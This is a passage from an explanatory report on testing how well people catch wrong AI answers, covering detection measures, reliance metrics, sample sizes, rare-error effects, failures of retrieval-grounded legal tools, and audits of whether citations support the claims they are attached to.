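Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. It is zero when people reject right and wrong answers equally often. Acceptance bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. When c is zero, people accept wrong answers as often as they reject right ones. As c rises, people accept both right and wrong answers more readily.

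Suppose a team tests four designs, each with 100 wrong and 100 right answers. With the plain design, people reject 40 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03, and c is half of 1.53, or 0.77. The table gives the results for all four invented designs. "Accuracy" is the share of all answers that people correctly reject or accept. The last column assumes that people reject wrong and right answers at the same rates when only 10% of answers are wrong.

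| Design | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy, 50% wrong | Accuracy, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Better detection | 60 | 12 | 1.43 | 0.46 | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| Blanket doubt | 60 | 22 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| Reassurance | 25 | 4 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 60.5% | 88.9% |

People catch the same number of errors with the second and third designs, so a report that counted only rejected wrong answers would rank the two equal. But people using the third design are no better at telling wrong answers from right ones than people with the plain page. They are just more suspicious, and they also reject 12 more right answers. People using the second design reject answers a little more readily too, but they catch more errors mostly because they are better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

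The fourth design makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Its d′ is slightly higher than the plain design's, but the difference is far too small for a test of this size to detect, while c rises by almost half a standard deviation. If only 10% of answers are wrong, people using this design are more accurate than those using the other three, even though they miss 75% of the errors. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be even more accurate, at 90%.

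Subtracting F from H without the z function can give the wrong verdict. The difference is 30 points for the plain design and 38 for blanket doubt, which looks like an improvement. But most cases on a bell curve lie near the middle, so moving the threshold towards the middle changes the difference even when the groups stay where they were. The z function corrects for this if both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. If they don't, d′ can change a little when only the threshold has moved. Testers can check these assumptions by asking people how sure they are of each decision instead of asking only for a yes or no.

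*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied these measures to people checking information that an AI had extracted, and found that both the information people saw beforehand and the design of the display affected how well they caught errors. Published values need care because studies define a hit differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a hit means following correct advice. This definition leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in that paper means that people tend to reject advice.

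### Asking for the user's own answer first

A person who accepts a right answer may have judged it well, or may already have thought the same thing before reading it. To tell these apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. They exclude cases where the advice matched the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves.

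Relative AI reliance measures how often a person switches to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often a person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it most. Showing these words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could be due to chance. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust survey would not have detected the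 change.

When the AI contradicted people who had no highlighting, they followed it 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong, which puts d′ close to zero. This makes it doubtful that they could largely recognise wrong advice, which is how the researchers interpreted the 71.9%. They probably just stuck to their first answers. The highlighting seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong somewhat, since it raised their use of right advice more than their use of wrong advice, but the researchers did not directly test the difference between those two changes.

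*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did make that comparison. Adding explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. When most advice is right, following more of it raises the overall score even if people are no better at choosing which advice to follow.

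"Appropriate reliance" also has competing definitions. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes three main views and finds little research on which is valid. Under the traditional view, a person has relied on the AI appropriately if they were already right and saw the AI agree, even if they ignored its answer. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude that case.

Having people answer before they see the AI's reply suits doctors, who normally form their own opinion. Berger and colleagues applied a similar analysis to over 41,000 judgments, many of them medical. When the AI contradicted people, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. The approach fits a question-answering page less well, because someone who looks up an obscure fact usually has no answer in mind, and having to guess first may make them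 read the reply more critically than usual. For such a page, counting how many right and wrong answers people reject is probably closer to real use.

### What each mistake costs

A test measures how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones, but whether a change is worthwhile also depends on how serious those mistakes are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people check every answer they reject. Checking a right answer wastes one minute. The next table uses the invented rates from the four designs and assumes first that accepting a wrong answer takes up 3 minutes more than checking it would have, then 10 minutes more.

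| Design | Missed errors | Needless checks | Cost if a miss costs 3 minutes | Cost if a miss costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 90 | 270 | 690 |
| Better detection | 40 | 108 | 228 | 508 |
| Blanket doubt | 40 | 198 | 318 | 598 |
| Reassurance | 75 | 36 | 261 | 786 |

Better detection loses the least time in both cases. Blanket doubt is worse than the plain page when mistakes waste little time and better when they waste a lot. Reassurance is the reverse, and is better than the plain page whenever a missed error wastes less than 3.6 minutes. The makers of a product that suggests films could therefore defend a design that only made people more accepting, but the makers of one that gives drug doses could not.

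The same reasoning gives the best threshold for when an individual reader should check an answer. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes how to derive this threshold from the payoffs using signal detection theory. In this example, an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 25% if missing an error wastes 3 minutes, and above about 9% if it wastes 10. In the second case, a reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all should check every answer, because 10% are wrong, which is above the threshold.

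People can also be too suspicious of AI answers. In one set of hotel-review judgments that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. People who had the AI's help would have done better by following it more often, even if they got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Testers also set the penalty for each kind of error, whether or not they mean to. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, so participants missed out on the same amount whether they accepted a fake review or rejected a genuine one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. A team testing a medical product could reasonably pay more for catching an error than for accepting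 a correct answer.

### How many people, and how many questions

The invented example has 100 wrong and 100 right answers per design, which is too few to rule out that the two designs work equally well. The improvement in d′ from 1.03 to 1.43 is 0.40, but its margin of error would be about 0.58 in either direction. A team would need about 430 judgments of wrong answers and 430 of right ones for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. If every participant judged four wrong answers and four right ones, that would take about 108 people per design.

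Even this is optimistic, because it treats judgments by the same person as independent. Cautious people tend to reject more than trusting people do. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed for a correlation of 0.20 between one person's judgments. With that correlation, four judgments from one person provide about as much information on the average rejection rate as two and a half from different people. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by showing every participant every design, so that a cautious person counted equally in all of them. But a design seen early may influence how people treat later ones.

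Villavicencio and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 45 people per design, and Kim and colleagues used pilot data to set a minimum of 300 in total. It is easier to detect that a design changes how often people accept answers than that it changes acceptance of right and wrong answers by different amounts, but only the second result shows better discrimination. Even ignoring the correlation, a test with 48 people per design and four wrong answers each would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the invented improvement in d′. If an experiment of ordinary size finds no difference, it may have missed a useful one.

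It is also hard to calculate d′ for one person from only a few answers. Someone who rejects all four wrong answers has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* avoids this by adding half a hit to the count and one to the number of trials, which turns four out of four into 0.90. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, use a different rule that gives 0.875. Someone who judges four wrong and four right answers without a mistake therefore has a d′ of 2.56 under the first rule and 2.30 under the second. With so few answers per person, it is safer to fit one statistical model to everyone's judgments, with terms for differences between people and between questions.

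Adding participants can't make up for testing too few questions. Suppose that people reject each of four wrong answers 40% of the time, and that a new display happens to expose one of them, raising its rejection rate to 90% and leaving the others unchanged. The average rises to 52.5%. With a thousand participants, that increase would be highly statistically significant, even though the display helped with only one question. The car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues had this weakness. A better test would use dozens of wrong answers, covering the kinds of error the product makes, and show each participant only a few.

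### When errors are rare

In the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong. This makes testing efficient, but most products are wrong much less often. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

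*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting increases the error rate when each voter is wrong more often than right. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

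Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The true drop in willingness may be smaller than estimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger drops, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

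For an answer page, the equivalent would be a rise in c. If d′ for the plain design stayed at 1.03 and c rose by 0.5 (an invented figure), people would reject 23% of wrong answers instead of 40%, and 4% of right answers instead of 10%. A team that measured 40% in a half-wrong test would then overstate detection in use by almost a factor of two. Nobody knows the real rise for generated answers, because these experiments had people look for shapes, weapons or tumours. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) provides related evidence from AI tools. It set an AI's error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% and found that people used the AI less after seeing more errors. A half-wrong test may therefore make participants warier than the product's users.

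The error rate people expect seems to matter as much as the actual rate. The students in the blood-cell experiment knew what share of the cells was cancerous. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, because this feedback teaches them how rare targets are. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment got no such feedback and did not know that half the answers were wrong, so the high error rate may have influenced them less. Users of a real product rarely get immediate feedback either, but many start out expecting the product to be right.

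The direct solution is to run part of the test with a realistic share of errors. In the invented example, if one answer in ten were wrong, a team would need about 190 judgments of wrong answers and 1,700 of right ones per design to detect the same improvement in d′. That is a little over twice as many judgments as in the half-wrong version, and would take 190 people judging ten answers each. If people accepted more answers when errors were rare, the team would need more judgments, because there would be fewer rejections to compare.

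Airports seed errors into everyday work. Many countries require a system that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners at once when they have found one. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but it may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 extra searches that always contained a target into 250 ordinary ones in which targets were rare. People then found more of the rare targets without more false alarms. The benefit depended on the extra targets resembling the real ones, and the researchers think it came from making targets seem more common.

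An answer service could do something similar with staff who review its output, as long as it removed the planted errors before anyone else saw them. Reviewers who practised on invented dates might get better at noticing wrong dates but not at noticing a missing exception to a rule. Their detection rate would also be a poor estimate of what ordinary readers catch, since the reviewers would know that someone was planting errors.

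## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Before changing what users see, a company can try to reduce errors in its answers. The usual method is grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first retrieves documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Grounding lowers error rates, but it adds a search that can fail.

### One legal question, step by step

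*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes two legal research tools that gave wrong answers to the question "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?", each failing at a different step. American courts used this standard for thirty years to decide whether a state's restrictions on abortion were constitutional. The Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022, so the correct answer is that it no longer applies.

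The system first turns the question into a search. Many products use a model to rewrite the user's words, perhaps adding technical terms or the name of a leading case. Here, adding *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 ruling behind the standard, would steer the search towards old judgments. An overly literal search can also fail. Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, fetched articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it had not first identified the question as one about negligence. Users can notice a bad search only if the product shows them what it searched for.

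Next, the system retrieves passages and ranks them. A common method converts the question and every stored passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system takes the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. If it is set to take the top five, it takes five even when none is relevant, unless engineers have also set a minimum similarity score.

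Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool credited him with a real case decided by a different judge. It probably retrieved the case because the short document uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name is William Luther. A lawyer reading a results page instead of a written answer might have noticed that Wilgarten's name was missing from every entry.

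Retrieval can also return a page that is false or out of date. In a preliminary test on the undue burden standard, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned that case, but the answer was wrong because it relied on the case's description of *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled. The user could see both the citation and a favourable symbol from LexisNexis's service for checking whether a case is still good law. The symbol was accurate for *Reynolds*, but it made the wrong answer look more reliable.

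The system then puts the passages into the prompt with the question and some instructions. It often has to shorten them, and may cut the sentence that limits a rule or reports its repeal. The passages may also conflict, as a 2019 judgment and a 2023 article on this standard would. Users can't see either problem unless the product displays the text it gave the model. Magesh and colleagues tested three legal tools, all of which listed the documents they had retrieved but not which parts the model received. When an answer left out an essential fact, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had received it.

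Finally, the model writes the answer, and it can misread an accurate page. Ask Practical Law AI replied that the undue burden standard applies to restrictions on abortion before a fetus is viable. It cited three articles that all discuss the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, and one mentions it in the title, so a reader could have caught the mistake from the list of sources. Most misreadings take more work to find. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, reported that a court had recognised players' rights to the things they created in the online game Second Life, but the judge was only describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

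The model can also fill gaps in the retrieved text from memory. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses reference texts designed to elicit this. One states that visitors to Britain must pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care as they do, but it does not mention what the surcharge buys. A model might easily add that healthcare is then free for the whole family, and the reader could not tell which sentences came from the text.

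### How much grounding helps

The benefit of retrieval depends heavily on the questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with another model asking follow-up questions as the user. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside programming, the researchers counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. Web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%, but GPT-5.2 did not improve on the legal questions.

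These percentages mostly count claims, so the share of answers with at least one bad claim would be higher. But Fan and colleagues chose subjects that web pages seldom cover. They report that an earlier model, GPT-5, used web search to get 95.1% of questions right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one undisputed answer. A team can't estimate its own product's error rate from either test without knowing which kind of question its users ask.

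Search most obviously helps with invented references, because the model can find real ones. It does less to ensure that the model reports them correctly. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The choice of search system matters too. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from five companies and traced most of the variation in citation quality to the company rather than the individual model.

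### Errors in specialist legal tools

Legal research should suit grounding well, because the publishers own large, carefully edited databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive told an interviewer in 2024 that grounding reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these products that spring with 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They had registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not pick the ones that went badly. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. The last three columns show how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinated answers, some of which had several causes.

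| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable source | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI answered far fewer questions. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45% each from Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw. Lexis+ AI would have gained most from better search, whereas Westlaw often found useful documents but misinterpreted them. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake.

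All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. That comparison probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of these two tools' advantage therefore came from answering less often.

The Westlaw tool sometimes based a statement on an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's own service had marked with a red flag. This may have been intended to avoid recommending bad law, but it removed the warning while leaving the statement in place, which made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

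The study's questions were deliberately difficult, and the products have changed since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covered neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, so errors still happen, though one case is not enough to estimate how often.

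Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the nearest thing to a retest, included neither company. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 legal research questions without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78 to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which searched the open web, scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, and vendors could withdraw before publication. Graders gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinated.

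The test also recorded how often each tool reported that it had not found the right documents. Midpage and ChatGPT each did so on eight questions and Alexi on two. ChatGPT would report that it could not find a judgment and then answer from memory, sometimes earning partial credit. A user who reads such a reply at least knows that the search failed.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

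When a model gives a wrong answer after a search, it may have misread good passages, or the passages may not have contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by defining passages as sufficient if they support at least one plausible answer to the question. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage placing Ali in Paris is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage would be sufficient if it also mentioned that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

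Retrieved passages can count as sufficient even if the plausible answer they support is false. If the question is where someone was born, any place the passages give as the birthplace will do. Software can therefore judge sufficiency while a product is running, before anyone knows the right answer. But a false page can also pass. The forum joke about keeping cheese on pizza with glue would count as sufficient if nothing else retrieved contradicted it.

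Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to judge whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer a question. Their prompt gave it one worked example and told it to break the question into smaller ones, answer those from the passages and then give a verdict. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer was right 81% of the time, but a live product could not use that check because it requires having the correct answer already.

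The researchers then looked at how models answered the same kind of cases. The table gives results for the human-labelled set, in which slightly under half the questions came with passages that were insufficient to answer them.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages | Right, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
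| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly far more often when the passages were insufficient, and Gemma somewhat more often. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered wrongly at similar rates whether or not the passages were sufficient. All five still declined more often than they answered wrongly. On three larger sets of questions labelled by Gemini, wrong answers often outnumbered refusals, especially when a question required several facts. The first results come from a human-labelled set with only about 50 insufficient cases, so one answer changes a percentage by about two points.

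Adding passages also made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this drop is intended, since a model should answer once it has the facts. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any passages makes a model more confident, whether or not they help.

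Grounding made Mistral 7B, a small open model, far more useful but did little to reduce the number of wrong answers a user would see. On a set of questions that each required several facts, adding retrieved passages raised its share of right answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, but its share of wrong answers only fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. The share of questions it declined to answer dropped from 29.8% to 11.8%.

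Blocking the answer whenever the passages are insufficient would also block many right answers, because on the larger sets the leading models got 35 to 62% of such questions right. In some cases the model had learned the answer in training, in others the passages supplied the one fact it lacked, and in others it guessed correctly between yes and no. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency verdict with the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Among the questions the system still answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

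### Whether newer models still answer

Those models date from 2024. In November 2026, Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Each question had three parts, and the reference text covered one, two or all of them. Given the text but no instructions for using it, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the text did not cover. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the text and point out anything missing, the rate fell to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, the rate fell from 90% to 6%.

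The remaining errors were subtler. When a text said that many job sites prohibit bots, the answer was a flat "no", and a requirement of most courses was stated without the "most". Haiku had also graded the answers, including its own, and it noticed few of these changes. Among the parts that Haiku had answered from the text under the stricter instruction, it found an unsupported addition in 2%, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found one in 17%. These rates are rough, because Mohammadi's pilot used only 30 combinations of question and text, all by one author. But a reader comparing such an answer with its source might well miss the difference too.

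An instruction worked much less well in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The models were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents. Some also refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered. Mohammadi's texts were short, with clear gaps. A model may find it harder to recognise that documents are insufficient when they are on the right subject but lack the crucial fact, as retrieved documents can be.

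Instructions help even less when a passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading passages. With all five prompting methods, the models declined to answer far less often when the passages were misleading than when the evidence was missing. The models may have been checking whether the passages offered an answer, which misleading passages do.

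Newer models are not always more cautious. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-5 chose it 19% of the time and the older GPT-4o 38%. Because the test removed answer options rather than passages, it is only indirect evidence about grounding. None of these tests covered the largest models available in late 2026. The problem Joren and colleagues described persists in smaller models, which companies often use because they are cheap and fast.

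### Showing users what the search found

Since the answer's wording reveals so little about the search, a designer could show separately what the search found. The interface could warn that few good matches turned up, show the passages before the answer, or set conflicting sources side by side. The table lists the errors each design should expose, judging only from how it works.

| What went wrong | Notice of weak evidence | Passages first | Conflicts side by side |
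|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant found | Yes | Yes, if they are visibly off topic | No |
| False or outdated page | No | Sometimes, from the date or publisher | Only if a better page was also found |
| Sources conflict | Yes, if the check covers conflicts | If the reader compares them | Yes |
| Correct page misread | No | If the reader finds the sentence | Rarely |
| Gap filled from memory | Yes, if it checks every part of the question | If the reader notices what is missing | No |

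The similarity score from the ranking step is a poor trigger for a notice that the retrieved documents are insufficient, because a passage can match a question closely without answering it. The generated answer is not much better. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested four methods that use the generated answer to judge whether the documents were sufficient. The test used invented news stories, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. The methods ranked sufficient documents above insufficient ones 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

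Judging the passages directly works better, but false alarms would be common. The scores Joren and colleagues report for Gemini imply that it misclassified about 6% of sufficient sets of passages and about 8% of insufficient ones. If retrieval fell short on 100 of 1,000 questions, the notice would appear correctly on about 92 of them and wrongly on about 58 others, so nearly four in ten notices would be mistaken. Even when the notice is correct, the answer may still be right, because the notice describes only the evidence. More specific wording might help, such as "The sources cover the surcharge but not what it pays for".

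Showing the passages first would restore the titles, dates and publishers of an ordinary results page. Users might then have noticed the Ask Practical Law AI mistake, since the title of one article revealed it, but probably not the mistake about *Reynolds*, a real case with a favourable symbol beside it. Reading the passages also takes up some of the time that generated answers save.

An interface can show conflicting sources side by side only if the model detects the conflict. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in every task with conflicting sources and declined to answer, while many other models relied on a single source. A model that detects a conflict could display it instead of declining, which would address the one-sided answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found, whose sources had covered both sides. But this could also make settled questions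 look open. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it wrongly answered that a federal appeals court had not settled how employees must prove retaliation for taking family leave. It treated older decisions by lower courts, which no longer counted, as conflicting with that court's own recent ruling. Showing the two sides in equal columns would have made this mistake more convincing, so the display would need to show each source's date and authority.

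The tests of grounding in this section measured what models write, and none of them showed readers these three displays, so they can't establish whether any of the designs improves detection. Google has used a notice about poor matches on ordinary results pages since 2020, but Robertson and colleagues' counts show how often it appeared, not whether people heeded it. A proper test would plant each kind of retrieval error separately, because a notice could work well for missing evidence while its absence reassured people about an outdated page.

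## How often cited pages support the answer

Most grounded answers come with citations, usually small links after a sentence or a row of site names beside the text. Clicking a citation leads to the title, date and publisher, which a search results page showed without a click. Readers can use a citation to catch a mistake only if the cited page exists, opens and addresses the claim. Since 2023, several audits have tested what readers would find if they clicked.

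### What a citation has to get right

Citations fail in four ways. The link may not work. It may lead to a different source from the one the answer describes, such as a blog when the answer credits a government report. The page may be the right one but not contain the claim it is cited for, which is a failure of citation support. Finally, a claim that needs a citation may have none.

Readers notice a dead link as soon as they click it. Missing support is much harder to establish, because they have to read the whole page to be sure the claim isn't there. Even a sentence that the cited page supports can be false if the page is wrong.

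Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later work often builds on. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, counting only statements that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. They hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempt only remarks about the system itself and questions to the user.

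The table scores an invented answer about a footbridge, with five statements and six citations, labelled A to F.

| Statement | Citations | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1968. | A | The opening year | Yes | A |
| It is 140 metres long and open to cyclists. | B, C | B has the length, C the rule on cyclists | Yes, by both together | B, C |
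| The council closed it in 2019. | D | A different bridge | No | None |
| The repairs cost £2 million. | None | – | No | – |
| It reopened in 2021 after safety tests. | E, F | E has the reopening date, F has neither fact | No | None |

Citation recall = 2 supported statements ÷ 5 = 40%

Citation precision = 3 citations that count ÷ 6 = 50%

B and C each support only half of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it. E also supports half of its sentence, but it doesn't count because no page supports the other half, about the safety tests.

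A developer could raise either score while lowering the other. If the system kept only citation A, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, recall would be high and precision close to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore also combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is 44% here.

Both scores depend on what counts as one statement. If the two sentences that each contain two facts were split, the answer would have seven statements, four of them supported, and E would now count. Recall would rise to 57% and precision to 67% without any change to the answer. Two audits can therefore disagree widely about the same product just because one scores sentences and the other scores facts.

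### The 2023 baseline

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four answer engines in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, questions just posted on Reddit and essay titles from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers screened and trained 34 paid workers, who read the cited pages and judged whether they supported each sentence of the answer. Usually one worker judged each answer, but three judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed more than 82% of the time.

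| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Average recall was 51.5%, the figure people usually quote, but YouChat lowered it by rarely citing anything. The other three systems averaged 65%.

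The workers rated the engine with the least precise citations as the most useful and the engine with the most precise ones as the least useful. The correlation between citation precision and rated usefulness was −0.96, but it comes from only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying text from sources makes citations more precise but can make answers less useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources. Its citations supported those sentences, which did not answer the question.

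Recall was lower on the All Souls questions (44.3%), which few web pages answer directly, than on old Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia (63.4%). Liu and colleagues suspect that when the search finds nothing suitable, engines still answer, but without citations. If so, a paragraph with no links is modest evidence that the search failed, though a reader would have to know how often that engine normally cites.

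### Journalists check the links

By 2025 more chatbots could search the web, and news organisations began to test how they credited reporting. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, tested the basic skill of naming the page that a passage came from. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3. The researchers marked the 1,600 replies by hand.

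Together, the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its replies. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages for 154 of its 200 prompts, and it often invented the address even when it had identified the right article.

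The researchers chose only excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the comparison favours the search engine. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, which is a valid reason for a tool to miss an article but not to name the wrong one. Because the tools had no claims to support, the test measures only how often they got the page or the address wrong, not how often a correctly cited page supports a claim.

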